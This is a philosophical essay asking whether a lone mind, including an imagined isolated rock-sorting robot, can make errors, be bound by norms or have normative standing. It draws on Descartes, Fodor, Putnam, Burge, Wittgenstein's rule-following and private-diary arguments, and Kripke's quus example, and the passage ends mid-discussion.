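# Whether a Solitary, Representing Mind Can Have Normative Standing

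## What it would be for a lone mind to have normative standing

Normative standing is the position of someone who can take on commitments, answer for them, and hold others to theirs. A tenant who signs a lease has it, and so does the landlord who complains when the rent is late. Philosophers disagree about where it comes from, and one way to bring out the disagreement is to ask whether a mind that had never met another could have it.

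Two traditions suggest different answers to whether a lone mind can have normative standing. One, usually traced to René Descartes in the seventeenth century, starts from an individual who represents a world and could in principle do so alone. Other people are then among the things the individual finds out about. The other tradition, which owes much to G. W. F. Hegel and, on many readings, to the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, holds that people become subject to norms, and hold one another to them, only through practices they share. Part of the disagreement is over what words mean, so this section defines its terms first.

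### The terms

A representation is an inner state that stands for something, accurately or inaccurately. Suppose someone at work remembers leaving the milk on the kitchen table. The memory stands for the milk, which is out of sight, and it is wrong if a flatmate has since put the milk away. Lo Presti (2020), in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, describes how the ability to represent might develop from something simpler. A creature that has often met one kind of thing followed by another learns to class the two together. It can later use an idea or a word to stand for the pair when neither is in view, which helps it plan. This account does not require other people, which is much of its appeal to anyone who thinks a mind can do without them.

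A norm is a standard by which a performance is correct or incorrect. A regularity is only what usually happens. Most people sneeze when they sniff pepper, for example, but someone who does not has made no mistake. In *Normativity and Community*, a defence of the social view, Kusch (2002) gives the example of escalators on the London Underground, where the rule is to stand on the right and walk on the left. Many tourists cannot read the signs, but most of them stand on the right anyway. They act in accordance with the rule without following it, because a follower must know on some level both what she is doing and what she is supposed to do. A follower can also break the rule on purpose, so Kusch does not count conditioned behaviour as rule-following, however regular it is.

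Normative statuses are easily confused with normative attitudes. A normative status is a commitment, entitlement, responsibility or authority that someone has. Someone has a normative attitude when she takes someone, perhaps herself, to have such a status. Suppose Anna borrows twenty pounds from Ben and both of them forget. Anna still owes the money, although nobody takes her to owe it. Suppose instead that Ben misremembers and presses Anna to repay a loan he never made. He then takes her to owe money that she doesn't owe.

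*From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition* (Brandom, 2015) traces part of the history of how statuses and attitudes have been thought to depend on each other. On the traditional picture, statuses exist independently of people's attitudes, and the attitudes are right when they match the statuses. Early modern writers began to move away from this view. The jurist Samuel Pufendorf, for example, allowed that a superior's right to command might rest on the subordinate's consent. Once some statuses depend on attitudes, one has to ask whose attitudes count, and for a solitary mind the only candidates are its own.

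Normative standing, then, takes more than having a status or two. It requires both parts of what Brandom's Hegel attributes to people who recognise one another, "the authority to make themselves and hold others responsible". It also differs from moral status, which is counting morally for one's own sake. It is wrong to kick a dog, but the dog is not answerable for chewing a shoe. Lo Presti makes this point about pets and extends it to machines. If some machines were sentient, people arguably ought to protect them from harm, but that protection would not make the machines answerable for anything. Confusing the two is mostly a danger to the animal, since an owner who treats a cat as an equal will end up blaming it for breaking standards it could never have followed.

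Legal personhood is also different from normative standing. A limited company can own a van and be sued over it because legislators gave companies that capacity. A newborn baby can inherit a house, and has both moral status and legal personhood, but does not yet have normative standing.

### Three ways of being alone

"Solitary" covers at least three conditions, and arguments that work against one of them often leave the others untouched.

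Daniel Defoe's Robinson Crusoe is the mildest case. He grows up among people, reaches his island as an adult and spends, by Kusch's count, twenty-six years on his own. He is physically alone, but it is harder to say whether he is socially alone. Anyone who spends an evening alone at home still anticipates blame and makes plans that involve friends, and perhaps Crusoe's exile differs only in length. Kusch reports that people's intuitions differ on this.

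A being isolated from birth is different because it has no remembered teachers to measure itself against. The usual examples are a wolf child before its capture and a Crusoe who somehow grew up alone on the island.

The most extreme case is a mind whose signs nobody else could understand even in principle. Wittgenstein introduced the idea in his *Philosophical Investigations*, where he describes a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate private sensations, which only the speaker can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* stresses that a journal in secret code does not qualify, because somebody else could in principle decipher it.

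The encyclopedia's account of Wittgenstein shows why the difference matters. On this account, his argument is against signs that can't be communicated, and we can still imagine a Crusoe, alone from birth, who gives his signs a meaning. This Crusoe's world is independent of his impressions of it, so it contains events he can remember or forget. He might be possible even if language is essentially social. Chess is essentially a game for two, yet a person can play against herself, provided nobody mistakes that for the standard case.

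Defenders of the social view differ over which kinds of solitude they mean to rule out. According to Kusch, most of them require only that a rule-follower should at some time have belonged to a group of rule-followers, a condition that Crusoe meets but the wolf child does not. Kusch himself requires that the person now be a participating member of a group in which others follow the same rule, which puts even Crusoe in doubt. Christopher Peacocke once proposed a much weaker condition, that one need only be able to imagine a community following the rule. The wolf child meets this condition, which seems to exclude only the mind with incommunicable signs. Critics complained that it hardly restricts anything.

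The middle case is the most interesting. Unless noted otherwise, "a solitary mind" means one that is isolated for its whole existence but uses signs that others could understand if there were any.

### The isolated robot and three tests

We can imagine a robot on a barren plain that has never met another agent. It picks up rocks, examines them, and for some of them writes "S" in a log that nobody will ever read. (The letter comes from a diary that Wittgenstein imagined.) Over the years, the S rocks have mostly been pale and layered. Today's rock is dark, with faint layers. The robot examines it for a while and writes "S".

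The example works only if the robot has a past. Kusch reports that both sides in the dispute agree that an agent who existed for a single moment could not follow a rule. The example also needs a borderline sample, because in a clear case everyone feels sure which answer continues the series, and it is then easy to miss the problem of what makes that answer right.

The error test is whether being right differs from seeming right to the agent. On Armstrong's careful statement of the test, which Kusch adopts, there must be something the agent can do that counts as thinking it is using the sign correctly, and something it can do that counts as using the sign correctly, and it must be possible to do the first without the second. The robot's deliberate "S" may count as thinking it is correct. Actual correctness is the difficulty. If an S rock is just whatever the robot marks "S", then the dark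 rock is an S rock because the robot marked it, and the robot cannot be mistaken. A mistake requires some standard beyond the robot's present verdict. That standard might come from the earlier samples, or from some use the marks have in the robot's life.

If there is such a standard, the binding test is whether it has authority over the robot or is only a yardstick that an observer applies. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is inaccurate, and its owner has a reason to replace it, but the scale has not neglected a duty. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, draws the same contrast with a courtroom example. A recording and a witness may both yield the true sentence that the defendant was at the scene. The court can check the recording only for accuracy, whereas the witness is under obligations that a person can keep or violate. A visiting geologist could likewise grade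 the robot's log against a textbook and find the dark rock misfiled, but this would not settle whether the grade has any authority over the robot. Kusch makes much the same point about the lifelong Crusoe. Outsiders can always describe what he does using their own distinction between seeming right and being right, but this only shows that he acts in accordance with a rule, like the tourists on the escalator.

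Some philosophers would deny that a mind could pass the error test without passing the binding test, because they think "correct" already implies "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) sets out the argument. If a speaker means green by "green", then it is correct for her to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green. Hardly anyone disputes that, but philosophers disagree about whether it follows that she *ought* to apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green.

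It is hard to say what this "ought" would require. Read literally, it obliges her to apply "green" to every green thing, which nobody could do. Suppose we weaken it, so that she ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green. Then, if the thing is red, it follows only that she has no duty to call it green, not that she has a duty to refrain. To fix this, Daniel Whiting replaces "ought" with "may", so that she may apply the word if and only if the thing is green.

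The more basic objection is that "correct" might only classify uses of a word as true or false, without implying that anyone ought to use the word one way or the other. Someone who calls a red door green has said something false, but we need another premise to conclude that she has done something she ought not to do. Defenders reply that correctness is always normative, and the argument continues. While it does, it is safer to apply the error test and the binding test separately. If correctness does turn out to imply obligation, separating the tests will do no harm, because any agent that passes the error test will also pass the binding test.

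An "ought" can also be weak. The force of an instrumental norm depends on the agent's having a certain goal, as in G. H. von Wright's example, "If you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it." If the robot needs S rocks to repair its shelter, it ought to mark them carefully. If it gives up on the shelter, it loses that reason for care. One can reasonably doubt whether a standard has authority over an agent that can drop it by changing its mind.

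The test for normative standing is whether an agent can undertake commitments, answer for them, and hold others to theirs. Nobody would complain about the robot's mark for the dark rock, because nobody relies on the log. If the robot struck out the mark, nobody would have a right to an explanation.

Standing presupposes both the possibility of error and authority. If whatever Anna later does will count as keeping her "promise", she has promised nothing. If what she promised has no authority over her, she has not committed herself to it. A mind that fails the error test therefore fails all three tests, though passing that one may not be enough for authority or standing.

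The robot is in one respect less isolated than the wolf child, because people built it. Engineers chose its sensors and the marks it can make, and may well have chosen its sorting routine. A community's purposes therefore shaped its design, although the robot never took part in that community as Crusoe did in his. The engineers' intentions are an obvious candidate for the standard that the error test requires, but it is less obvious that they have authority over the robot, which has no knowledge of them. Where an argument depends on the makers, it helps to imagine instead an exact duplicate of the robot that formed by chance.

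### The danger of settling the matter by definition

Defining normative standing as a relation between agents would settle the question quickly. Lo Presti writes that responsibility is a relation between at least two beings who can undertake and attribute it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, a paper about language models, holds that to undertake a commitment is to stand within a practice of reciprocal assessment, where others can challenge and sanction what one does. Normative standing is then a position in that practice, and we could not discover it by inspecting a system's abilities. If we take either claim as a definition, the robot has no standing simply because it is alone on the plain, and we learn nothing about its mind.

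It is easy to take the same shortcut with the word "rule". Kusch endorses Margaret Gilbert's analysis of social rules, which builds on the work of the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart. On her account, the members of a group regularly do a certain thing in certain circumstances, criticise anyone who fails to, and believe that each of them has a claim on every other member to do it. Nobody could satisfy this alone, but it was meant as an account of *social* rules, and it remains open how much of the account could be removed and still leave a rule.

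Kusch observes that many of the arguments in this debate appeal to intuitions about what "rule" really means. One side feels that the word stretches too far when applied to a lifelong isolate, the other that the isolate is similar enough to a group, and each thinks that the other begs the question. Leslie Stevenson concluded that the exercise was hardly worth the effort, since there is no reason to expect our concepts to settle cases that nobody has ever met. Kusch is somewhat less pessimistic. He does not expect rule-following to be social by definition, but he thinks one might come to see that its social nature is central to how people think about language and about themselves. Stevenson seems right about the word "rule", but one can still ask what other people contribute and whether anything else could contribute it.

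However we define normative standing, one remaining question is whether a mind can make errors or be bound by norms without other people. If it can't, the robot's odd marks are not mistakes at all, rather than mistakes that nobody is there to notice.

The other question is whether a lone mind could have everything that standing requires except company. Compare a chess player who has no opponent with someone who never learned the game. Neither is playing a match, but only the chess player could begin one if a stranger sat down at the board. Now suppose that a second robot arrives, picks up the dark rock and throws it on the reject pile. If the first robot could at once treat this as a challenge, and defend its mark or demand a reason, it had lacked only company. If it would need years of correction before anything it did could count as a defence, it had lacked something else as well.

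Writers who use the phrase "normative standing" have often already taken a side on whether a lone mind can have it. Fenoglio holds that no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status, so nothing in the first robot could have given it standing before the second one appeared. Sarma defines standing as an architectural capacity, which a machine has or lacks regardless of who else arrives. The definition in terms of commitments and answerability follows Fenoglio in treating standing as a position, but it leaves open whether a mind could be ready to occupy that position before anyone else arrives.

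## The solitary representing mind, from Descartes to cognitive science

René Descartes worked out the idea of a solitary mind that could represent a world in *Meditations on First Philosophy*, published in Latin in 1641. The narrator, whom commentators call the meditator, wants beliefs he can be certain of. He resolves to treat anything he has reason to doubt as if he knew it to be false, and to see what remains.

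### How the meditator comes to be alone

Descartes first doubts his senses, because they have misled him about things that are small or far away. It would seem mad to doubt on that ground that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe. But he has dreamt of sitting there while he lay undressed in bed, and he can find no certain sign that he is awake now. The possibility that he is dreaming gives him no reason to doubt arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is asleep or not. To doubt that as well, he supposes that whoever made him may have caused him to go wrong every time he adds. He keeps slipping back into his old opinions, so he finally imagines a powerful and cunning demon who spends all his energy on deceiving him.

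By the Second Meditation, Descartes has persuaded himself that there is no sky, no earth, no bodies and no other minds. Even a deceiving demon could not make him wrong about his own existence, because he must exist to be deceived. While he thinks, he must exist, at least as a thing that thinks. He can also be sure how things seem to him. There may be no light in the room, but he seems to see light, and he holds that this cannot be false.

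Descartes doubts the existence of other people as well as physical objects, and his ideas of other people do not prove that they exist. In the Third Meditation he says he could have formed those ideas from his ideas of himself, of bodies and of God, even if there were no other people in the world.

Descartes's meditator is an adult who has withdrawn to his study, and like Crusoe, he learned to talk from other people before he was alone. But he supposes something far more extreme, that his memories are false and he never had any teachers. He takes it for granted that his thoughts would still mean what they mean now. Descartes asks at length where his ideas come from, but he does not ask whether they could have any content if he had always been alone, as defenders of the social view think he should have.

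Some of the meditator's remaining thoughts are ideas, which Descartes compares to pictures of things. An idea cannot be false in itself, because whether he imagines a goat or a chimera, it is true that he imagines it. Mistakes arise when he judges that something outside him is as his idea presents it. Brandom (2006), in *Kantian Lessons about Mind, Meaning, and Rationality*, describes the result as a world with two kinds of stuff, one that by nature represents and one that by nature is represented. The representing kind, mental stuff, is *tanquam rem*, "as if of things". We know other things by representing them, but if we knew our thoughts only in that way, we would need further thoughts to represent them, and so on without end. So we must know our thoughts just by having them. Knowing anything else then requires showing that our ideas match what they represent.

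The error test therefore gives different results for how things seem to the meditator and for the fire. He cannot be wrong about how things seem to him, so on that subject there is no difference between being right and seeming right. He can be wrong about the fire, because his thinking does not determine whether it is there. Similarly, the isolated robot might be unable to be wrong about whether a rock looks like an S rock but able to be wrong about whether it is one, provided that something has settled what "S" stands for.

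### Representation without resemblance

Medieval philosophers took from Aristotle the view that a mind that perceives a thing correctly shares a form with it, and so resembles it somewhat as a picture does. In *Tales of the Mighty Dead*, Brandom argues that the new science made this hard to believe, because Copernicus's spinning Earth does not resemble the motionless Earth we seem to stand on. He says Descartes found a better model of representation in his own mathematics, where algebra represents geometry.

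The equation x² + y² = 1 describes a circle of radius 1, where x and y are a point's distances along two perpendicular axes. The point (0.6, 0.8), for example, is on the circle because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The equation does not look like a circle, but changes in the equation correspond to changes in the figure. Replacing the 1 with 4, for instance, doubles the radius. Relations between equations also correspond to relations between figures. The equation x + y = 1 describes a straight line, and the two solutions it shares with the circle's equation, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are the points where the line cuts the circle. The equation x + y = 2 shares no real solution with the circle's equation, so one can tell without drawing anything that its line misses the circle.

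An equation represents a circle only because it belongs to a system of equations that maps onto a system of figures, whereas a picture can resemble its subject by itself. Brandom concludes that to understand what one symbol represents, we have to look first at how it relates to other symbols. He thinks Descartes left this idea undeveloped, and that Spinoza and Leibniz turned it into the view that a thought gets its content from its role in reasoning.

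In *The Development of Descartes’ Idea of Representation by Correspondence* (2023), Ben-Yami argues for the link with mathematics on separate, historical grounds. In a notebook of 1619–20, Descartes solved equations with a hinged instrument fitted with sliding rulers, whose similar triangles give lengths of 1, x, x² and x³. To solve x³ = x + 2, one opens the arm until the length for x³ exceeds the length for x by 2, and then measures x, which is about 1.52. The lines represent numbers without resembling them. Descartes began to write up his mature theory of perception only in 1629, so he could have applied the technique there. In his *Optics* he observed that an engraver who respects perspective often represents a circle better with an oval than with another circle, and he told his readers to think of images in the brain in the same way.

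The evidence from the *Meditations* is more mixed. Descartes still likens ideas to pictures and explains their content in scholastic terms, which Brandom regards as backsliding. But the meditator also warns himself that his most common mistake is to judge that his ideas resemble things outside him. For example, his senses give him an idea of a very small sun, while astronomy gives him an idea of a sun many times larger than the earth, and these ideas cannot both resemble the sun.

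Even at its best, the geometrical pattern leaves out the choice of convention that determines what an equation represents. Perpendicular axes are a modern habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Descartes' Mathematics*, Descartes used slanting coordinates that suited the problem in hand. The equation x² + y² = 1 describes a circle if the axes are perpendicular but an ellipse if they meet at 60 degrees, so which curve it represents depends on the convention a geometer has adopted. The ideas of a lone mind could likewise map onto the world in more than one way, but nobody is there to choose the mapping. Brandom complains that Descartes is not very explicit about what makes something a representation *to* someone, and the view that minds represent by nature leaves this unexplained.

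### A rule for assent

Although the meditator is alone, he is not free to believe whatever he likes. In the Fourth Meditation Descartes asks how someone created by a good God can make mistakes. He answers that judgement involves two faculties, the intellect, which presents ideas, and the will, which affirms or denies them. Because only the intellect is limited, the will can assent to things that the intellect does not perceive clearly and distinctly ("vividly and clearly" in Jonathan Bennett's 2004 version). This is how we make mistakes, and we can avoid them by withholding judgement until we perceive the matter clearly.

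The rule is a norm rather than a regularity, since the meditator admits to innumerable mistakes. It also differs from the norm of believing what is true. Someone who guesses correctly has a true belief, but Descartes still blames him, because the understanding must perceive before the will decides. If the robot had such a will and wrote "S" for the dark rock on a hunch, it would be at fault even if the rock were an S rock.

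Descartes grounds the rule's authority in the "natural light", his name for our power to see that something must be so, rather than in God's command. Because God is no deceiver, whatever the meditator perceives clearly and distinctly is true, so the rule leads him to the truth and not just to a feeling of certainty. God also made the meditator's faculties good of their kind, which is why a mistake counts as a misuse of them. Descartes distinguishes a mere lack, such as a stone's lack of knowledge, from a privation, which is the lack of something that ought to be there. Hasty judgment involves a privation because the person fails to use his freedom as he should.

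The meditator even considers whether he can complain that God gave him so small an intellect or so large a will. He decides that he cannot, because God never owed him anything. He is not quite alone where norms are concerned, since he can misuse God's gifts. But this meets at most half of the standing test, because he may be answerable but cannot hold anyone else to anything.

Descartes also considers people who would rather deny that a powerful God exists than doubt everything else. They may think that they came to exist by fate, by chance or through a series of causes. He replies that the less power they attribute to their original cause, the more likely it is that they are always deceived. The duplicate robot that formed by chance is a good example, because nothing about its origin gives us reason to expect that what seems clear to it will be true.

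Part of the rule does not depend on God, because the meditator follows a version of it before he has proved that God exists. Even if the demon is real, he thinks, he can still take care not to agree to anything false. But his reason at that stage is conditional. He should withhold assent from whatever is doubtful if he wants to discover something certain. This is the same kind of "ought" as von Wright's advice about heating the hut, so a meditator who stopped caring about certainty could ignore it.

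The blame in the Fourth Meditation is supposed to be stronger than blame for choosing a poor means to an end, but without God only the natural light supports it. Antoine Arnauld, an early critic of the *Meditations*, objected that Descartes seemed to argue in a circle. He relies on clear and distinct perception to prove that God exists, and on God to justify relying on it. Scholars still disagree about whether he escapes. If he does not, he has described a norm that a lone mind could follow or break, but he has not shown why breaking it would be worse than choosing a poor means to an end. Brandom credits the meditator with an especially rigorous attempt to take responsibility for his own beliefs, though he thinks Kant was the first to make such responsibility the mark of a mind.

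### Two tests for machines

In the fifth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests for telling a real human being from a machine that looked and moved like one. The first is flexible speech. A machine might utter words, and even cry out that it is hurt when someone touches it in a certain place, but it could never arrange words in different ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human beings can. The second is general reason. A machine might do some things better than we do, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others, and its failures would reveal that it did not act from knowledge. Reason is a universal instrument, useful in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action. Descartes thought it practically impossible to fit enough arrangements into one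 machine to cope with everything that happens in life.

These tests are for an observer to apply. Descartes treats conversation as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. Nobody could give the isolated robot the speech test until a second agent arrived, but on his view it would already be settled whether the robot had a mind.

Later work on computation weakened Descartes's argument about general reason. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that, given suitable instructions, could carry out any computation that any other machine of its type could. Because it follows stored instructions, such a machine does not need a separate arrangement of parts for every task. Turing's result removes one of Descartes's main grounds for thinking that a mechanism can't reason, though it does not prove that one can.

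### Fodor's methodological solipsism

According to the computational theory of mind, thinking consists of operations on inner symbols. The operations are formal, meaning they depend on the symbols' shapes and arrangement, not on what the symbols stand for. A pocket calculator adds 7 and 5 the same way whether its owner is counting votes or sheep. A machine can derive "The plain is wet" from "If it rained, the plain is wet" and "It rained" by matching patterns, even if it has never had any contact with rain.

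Jerry Fodor argued in "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology" (1980) that if mental processes operate only on the form of representations, the truth of a belief makes no difference to what the believer does next, as long as the form stays the same. Someone who wrongly believes that there is a tiger behind the door will keep it shut as firmly as someone who is right. Fodor concluded that psychologists should explain what people do by how they represent the world, without referring to the world itself.

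Fodor also thought the alternative, studying people's relations to the things they think about, was impractical. Psychologists would need scientific descriptions of those things, such as the chemical description of salt, so they would have to wait for the other sciences to finish. He adopted solipsism only as a method and did not doubt that other people and things existed.

Fodor keeps Descartes's inner representations and uses them to explain each individual's behaviour, but he replaces the soul with a physical system. He also largely drops Descartes's rule for assent, under which the will can be to blame for assenting too soon. In Fodor's kind of theory, to believe something is to have a symbol that plays a certain causal role, which philosophers picture as a symbol in a "belief box". An observer may call it irrational for a symbol to enter the box on poor evidence, but a formal description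 of the process covers only what happens, not what ought to happen.

Brandom thinks the belief box retains an assumption from Descartes, that the intellect could supply ideas with their full content before the will accepted any of them. According to Brandom, Fodor has the same "layer-cake picture", in which a theorist first explains how inner states get their content and only later what it is to accept one as true. Gottlob Frege thought this order was backwards. For him, to entertain the thought that it rained is to accept various conditionals about it, such as that if it rained, the plain is wet. If so, a mind that accepted nothing could not entertain anything, and commitment would be part of having thoughts. Brandom sets out this alternative without arguing for it in the essay, so it challenges Fodor's view but does not refute it.

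### Whether the mind has lost the world

In his book *The Mind's Provisions*, the French philosopher Vincent Descombes makes a broader charge of Cartesianism against cognitive science. He thinks it leaves a thinker as cut off as Descartes's meditator was, in touch with representations and never with things. Descombes wants to show instead that the mind is "outside, in exchanges among people" (quoted in Parthemore's review of the book), and that people's heads contain only the physical conditions for taking part in those exchanges.

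Crane (2004), in another review of *The Mind's Provisions*, defends the cognitive scientists. He replies that they regard the mind as a natural object in causal contact with its surroundings, and that they don't have to claim that brains think. He cites Noam Chomsky, an eminent defender of the approach, who wrote that people think and that their brains provide the mechanisms. Descombes also argues that if a representation can be the same whether or not its object is there, it represents nothing. Crane replies that a belief about unicorns represents unicorns, although there aren't any, and that Descombes accepts earlier in the book that one can think about what does not exist.

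Hilary Putnam's term "narrow" makes the charge more exact. A mental state is narrow if ascribing it to someone does not entail that anything else exists. Fodor's method requires such states. But as Crane points out, the dominant view among philosophers of mind for about twenty years had been externalism about content, which holds that not all mental states are narrow. Fodor later decided that psychology could do without narrow content. The two best-known arguments for externalism have different consequences for a lone mind.

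In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on the other planet could have been in the same psychological state, narrowly described. Yet the word "water" referred to H₂O when the man on Earth said it and to XYZ when his double did. If words that refer to different things differ in meaning, then what is in a speaker's head does not determine what he means.

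In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), Tyler Burge varied the community instead of the chemistry. A patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same bodily history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for certain thigh ailments. There the patient's remark might be true, and he would have no beliefs about arthritis, because the word would not mean arthritis.

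Putnam's argument about water does not require other people, although he thought that speakers often rely on experts to fix what their words refer to. The stream on a lifelong Crusoe's island could help determine what his thoughts about water are about. Similarly, the robot's "S" might stand for whatever kind of rock its early samples belonged to. The dark rock would then be an S rock or not, regardless of the robot's verdict, and the robot would pass the error test on its own. But the early samples belonged to many kinds at once, including sedimentary rocks, pale rocks and rocks light enough to lift, and the samples alone do not determine which kind "S" stands for.

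Burge's case does depend on other people, and the patient seems to acknowledge that a norm binds him when he readily accepts correction. Some critics reply that the patient had his own concept, which did apply to his thigh, and was mistaken only about the word. Burge answers that we ordinarily describe such patients as having been wrong about their disease, not just about the word, and that they describe themselves the same way. But even if Burge is right, he has shown only that a community affects what its members think. Someone who never had a community might still have thoughts with different content.

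Externalism is a good answer to the complaint that cognitive science has cut the mind off from the world, but it helps less with the binding test. A thought about water may be true or false because of what is in the stream, but that does not show that the thinker has any obligation to get it right. Externalism also does not refute Descombes's claim that mental activity presupposes social institutions, and Crane counts this claim among the real disagreements between the two sides.

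### How Cartesian was Descartes?

Crane notes that Descartes would not have recognised himself in the picture of a mind cut off from the world, given his views on knowledge and on how mind and body affect each other. The meditator's solitude ends in the Third Meditation, where he finds that he has an idea of an infinite being, God, thinks that a finite mind could not have produced it, and concludes that God exists. Descartes adds that this idea is in some way prior to the meditator's idea of himself, since he could not recognise his own defects without the idea of something more perfect. By Putnam's definition, the meditator's idea of God is not narrow, because he could not have it unless something else existed. Fodor's method resembles a stage in the meditator's reasoning that he later moves beyond.

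Few philosophers now accept this proof of God's existence, and without it the meditator cannot get beyond the Second Meditation, where he is certain only of his own existence and thoughts. It is therefore fair to call Descartes's model without his theology "Cartesian", though the word describes his own beliefs poorly.

Before the Meditations went to the printer, Descartes sent it to several critics, and he urged readers not to judge it until they had read the objections and his replies. He also asked the theologians of the Sorbonne to correct any errors they found. He wanted other people's help in finding his mistakes, but it did not occur to him that being able to make a mistake at all might depend on other people.

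## Whether a lone rule-follower can make a mistake

The best-known reasons for thinking that a person needs other people in order to make a mistake come from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks what makes it true that someone is following one rule rather than another. Later he imagines a man who keeps a diary about a sensation, using a sign that only he could understand.

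### The pupil and the series

In §185 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has been taught to write out series of numbers. When the teacher says "add 2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, and he has passed tests with numbers up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1,000, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher tells him to look at what he has done, but he sees nothing wrong and insists that he went on in the same way. Showing him the old exercises again doesn't help, because they fit what he is doing now as well as they fit what the teacher wanted. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "add 2" as we would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000, and so on".

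The teacher will say that he meant the pupil to write 1,002 after 1,000. But he probably never thought about that step when he gave the order, and he can't have thought about every step, since there are infinitely many. He might add that he would have answered "1,002" if anyone had asked. That is only a claim about what he would have done, and the pupil could claim that he would have answered "1,004".

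Suppose the teacher explains that the last digits must go 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and then start again. The pupil may take this to hold only up to 1,000 as well. Every explanation consists of more signs, which he can also take in an unexpected way. At §198 Wittgenstein says that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". If only an interpretation can connect a rule with an action, then every action fits the rule on some interpretation and breaks it on another. At §201 he calls this a paradox, since nobody could then follow a rule or go against it.

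In the same section, Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they do. A driver who has learned to stop at red lights stops without first deciding what red means. Wittgenstein calls this a practice or custom, and denies that there could have been only one occasion on which someone followed a rule.

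At §202 Wittgenstein adds that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. He concludes that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because then the two would be the same. This is very close to the error test. If "privately" means that the follower's own opinion is the only standard, the conclusion is hard to dispute, but it remains open whether someone who lives alone has to be in that position.

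### The diary

In §258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a diarist who writes "S" in a calendar on every day that he has a certain sensation. The diarist can't define the sign in words, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes, as if pointing to it inwardly, in order to remember the connection correctly in future. Wittgenstein objects that nothing here would count as remembering it correctly. In the diarist's position, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which only means that we can't talk about "right" here.

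Some early critics took this for ordinary scepticism about memory and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, complained that the same doubt would make public language impossible too, since we also have to remember what "Tuesday" means. But the diarist's problem arises before there is anything for him to remember. Someone who misremembers the time of a train is wrong because the timetable gives a different time. The diarist can only compare one memory with another, which Wittgenstein likens at §265 to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Pears, in *Man as the Measure*, asks whether Crusoe's use of words might slip during his solitary years without his noticing. It could, but only if there was an earlier use for it to slip from, and the diarist has not established one by concentrating.

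At §270 Wittgenstein gives the sign "S" a use. The diarist finds that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen, so he can now report a rise without the instrument. He can be wrong about the rise, but it no longer matters whether he has recognised the sensation correctly, and pointing inwardly to it contributes nothing to the sign's use.

The diary argument is about signs that nobody else could understand, but the robot's "S" marks rocks, which are there whether or not the robot looks at them and which a geologist could pick up. The argument therefore does not show that the robot, or a hermit counting his goats, can't make mistakes.

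The example of the pupil poses a more serious problem for the robot, because the examples the pupil was given did not settle how to go on, even though numbers are as public as anything. The robot's earlier samples may also fail to settle whether the dark rock belongs with them. But this problem applies to the teacher as much as to the robot, and we would need a further argument to show that having other people around would help.

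### 68 plus 57

Saul Kripke gave that further argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Most earlier commentators thought the case against private language began at §243. Kripke thought Wittgenstein had already reached his conclusion by §202, and that the diary example only applied it to sensations. If so, the argument should cover isolated people as well as incommunicable signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke endorsed neither the problem nor the solution he described. He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

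Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. In the past, he suggests, she did not mean addition by "plus" but a different function, quaddition, or "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All her past sums fit both functions. For example, 20 and 30 give 50 either way, and 56 and 56 give 112. The functions first give different answers when one of the numbers reaches 57.

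The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic does not dispute. It is also the right answer to a speaker's question "What is 68 plus 57?" if she means addition by "plus", which the sceptic challenges her to show. He admits that it is crazy to suggest she meant something else. He lets her assume that her memory is perfect and that she has access to every fact about her past behaviour and her mind. If she still can't find a fact that made addition what she meant, he concludes that there was no such fact. The same argument applies to what she means now, so he concludes that nobody ever means anything by any word.

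The fact she needs must determine that she meant plus rather than quus, and it must also show why she is justified in answering 125.

### Instructions, images and simplicity

She might reply that she learned addition as a method, not just from examples. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", where to quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way unless it was made by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. She can define "count" in turn, but he can reinterpret that definition too, so she faces the same regress as the teacher.

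Mental images do not settle what a word means, even for words like "green" or the robot's "S", where they seem more promising. If the robot stores a picture of a pale, layered rock, it could compare each new rock with it for colour, texture or shape, and the picture does not determine which. Kripke's own example is the word "tabair", which means a chair at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a table anywhere else. A mental picture of a table would fit "table" and "tabair" equally well. Even if meaning addition came with a special feeling, as a headache does, that feeling would not settle what to say about 68 and 57.

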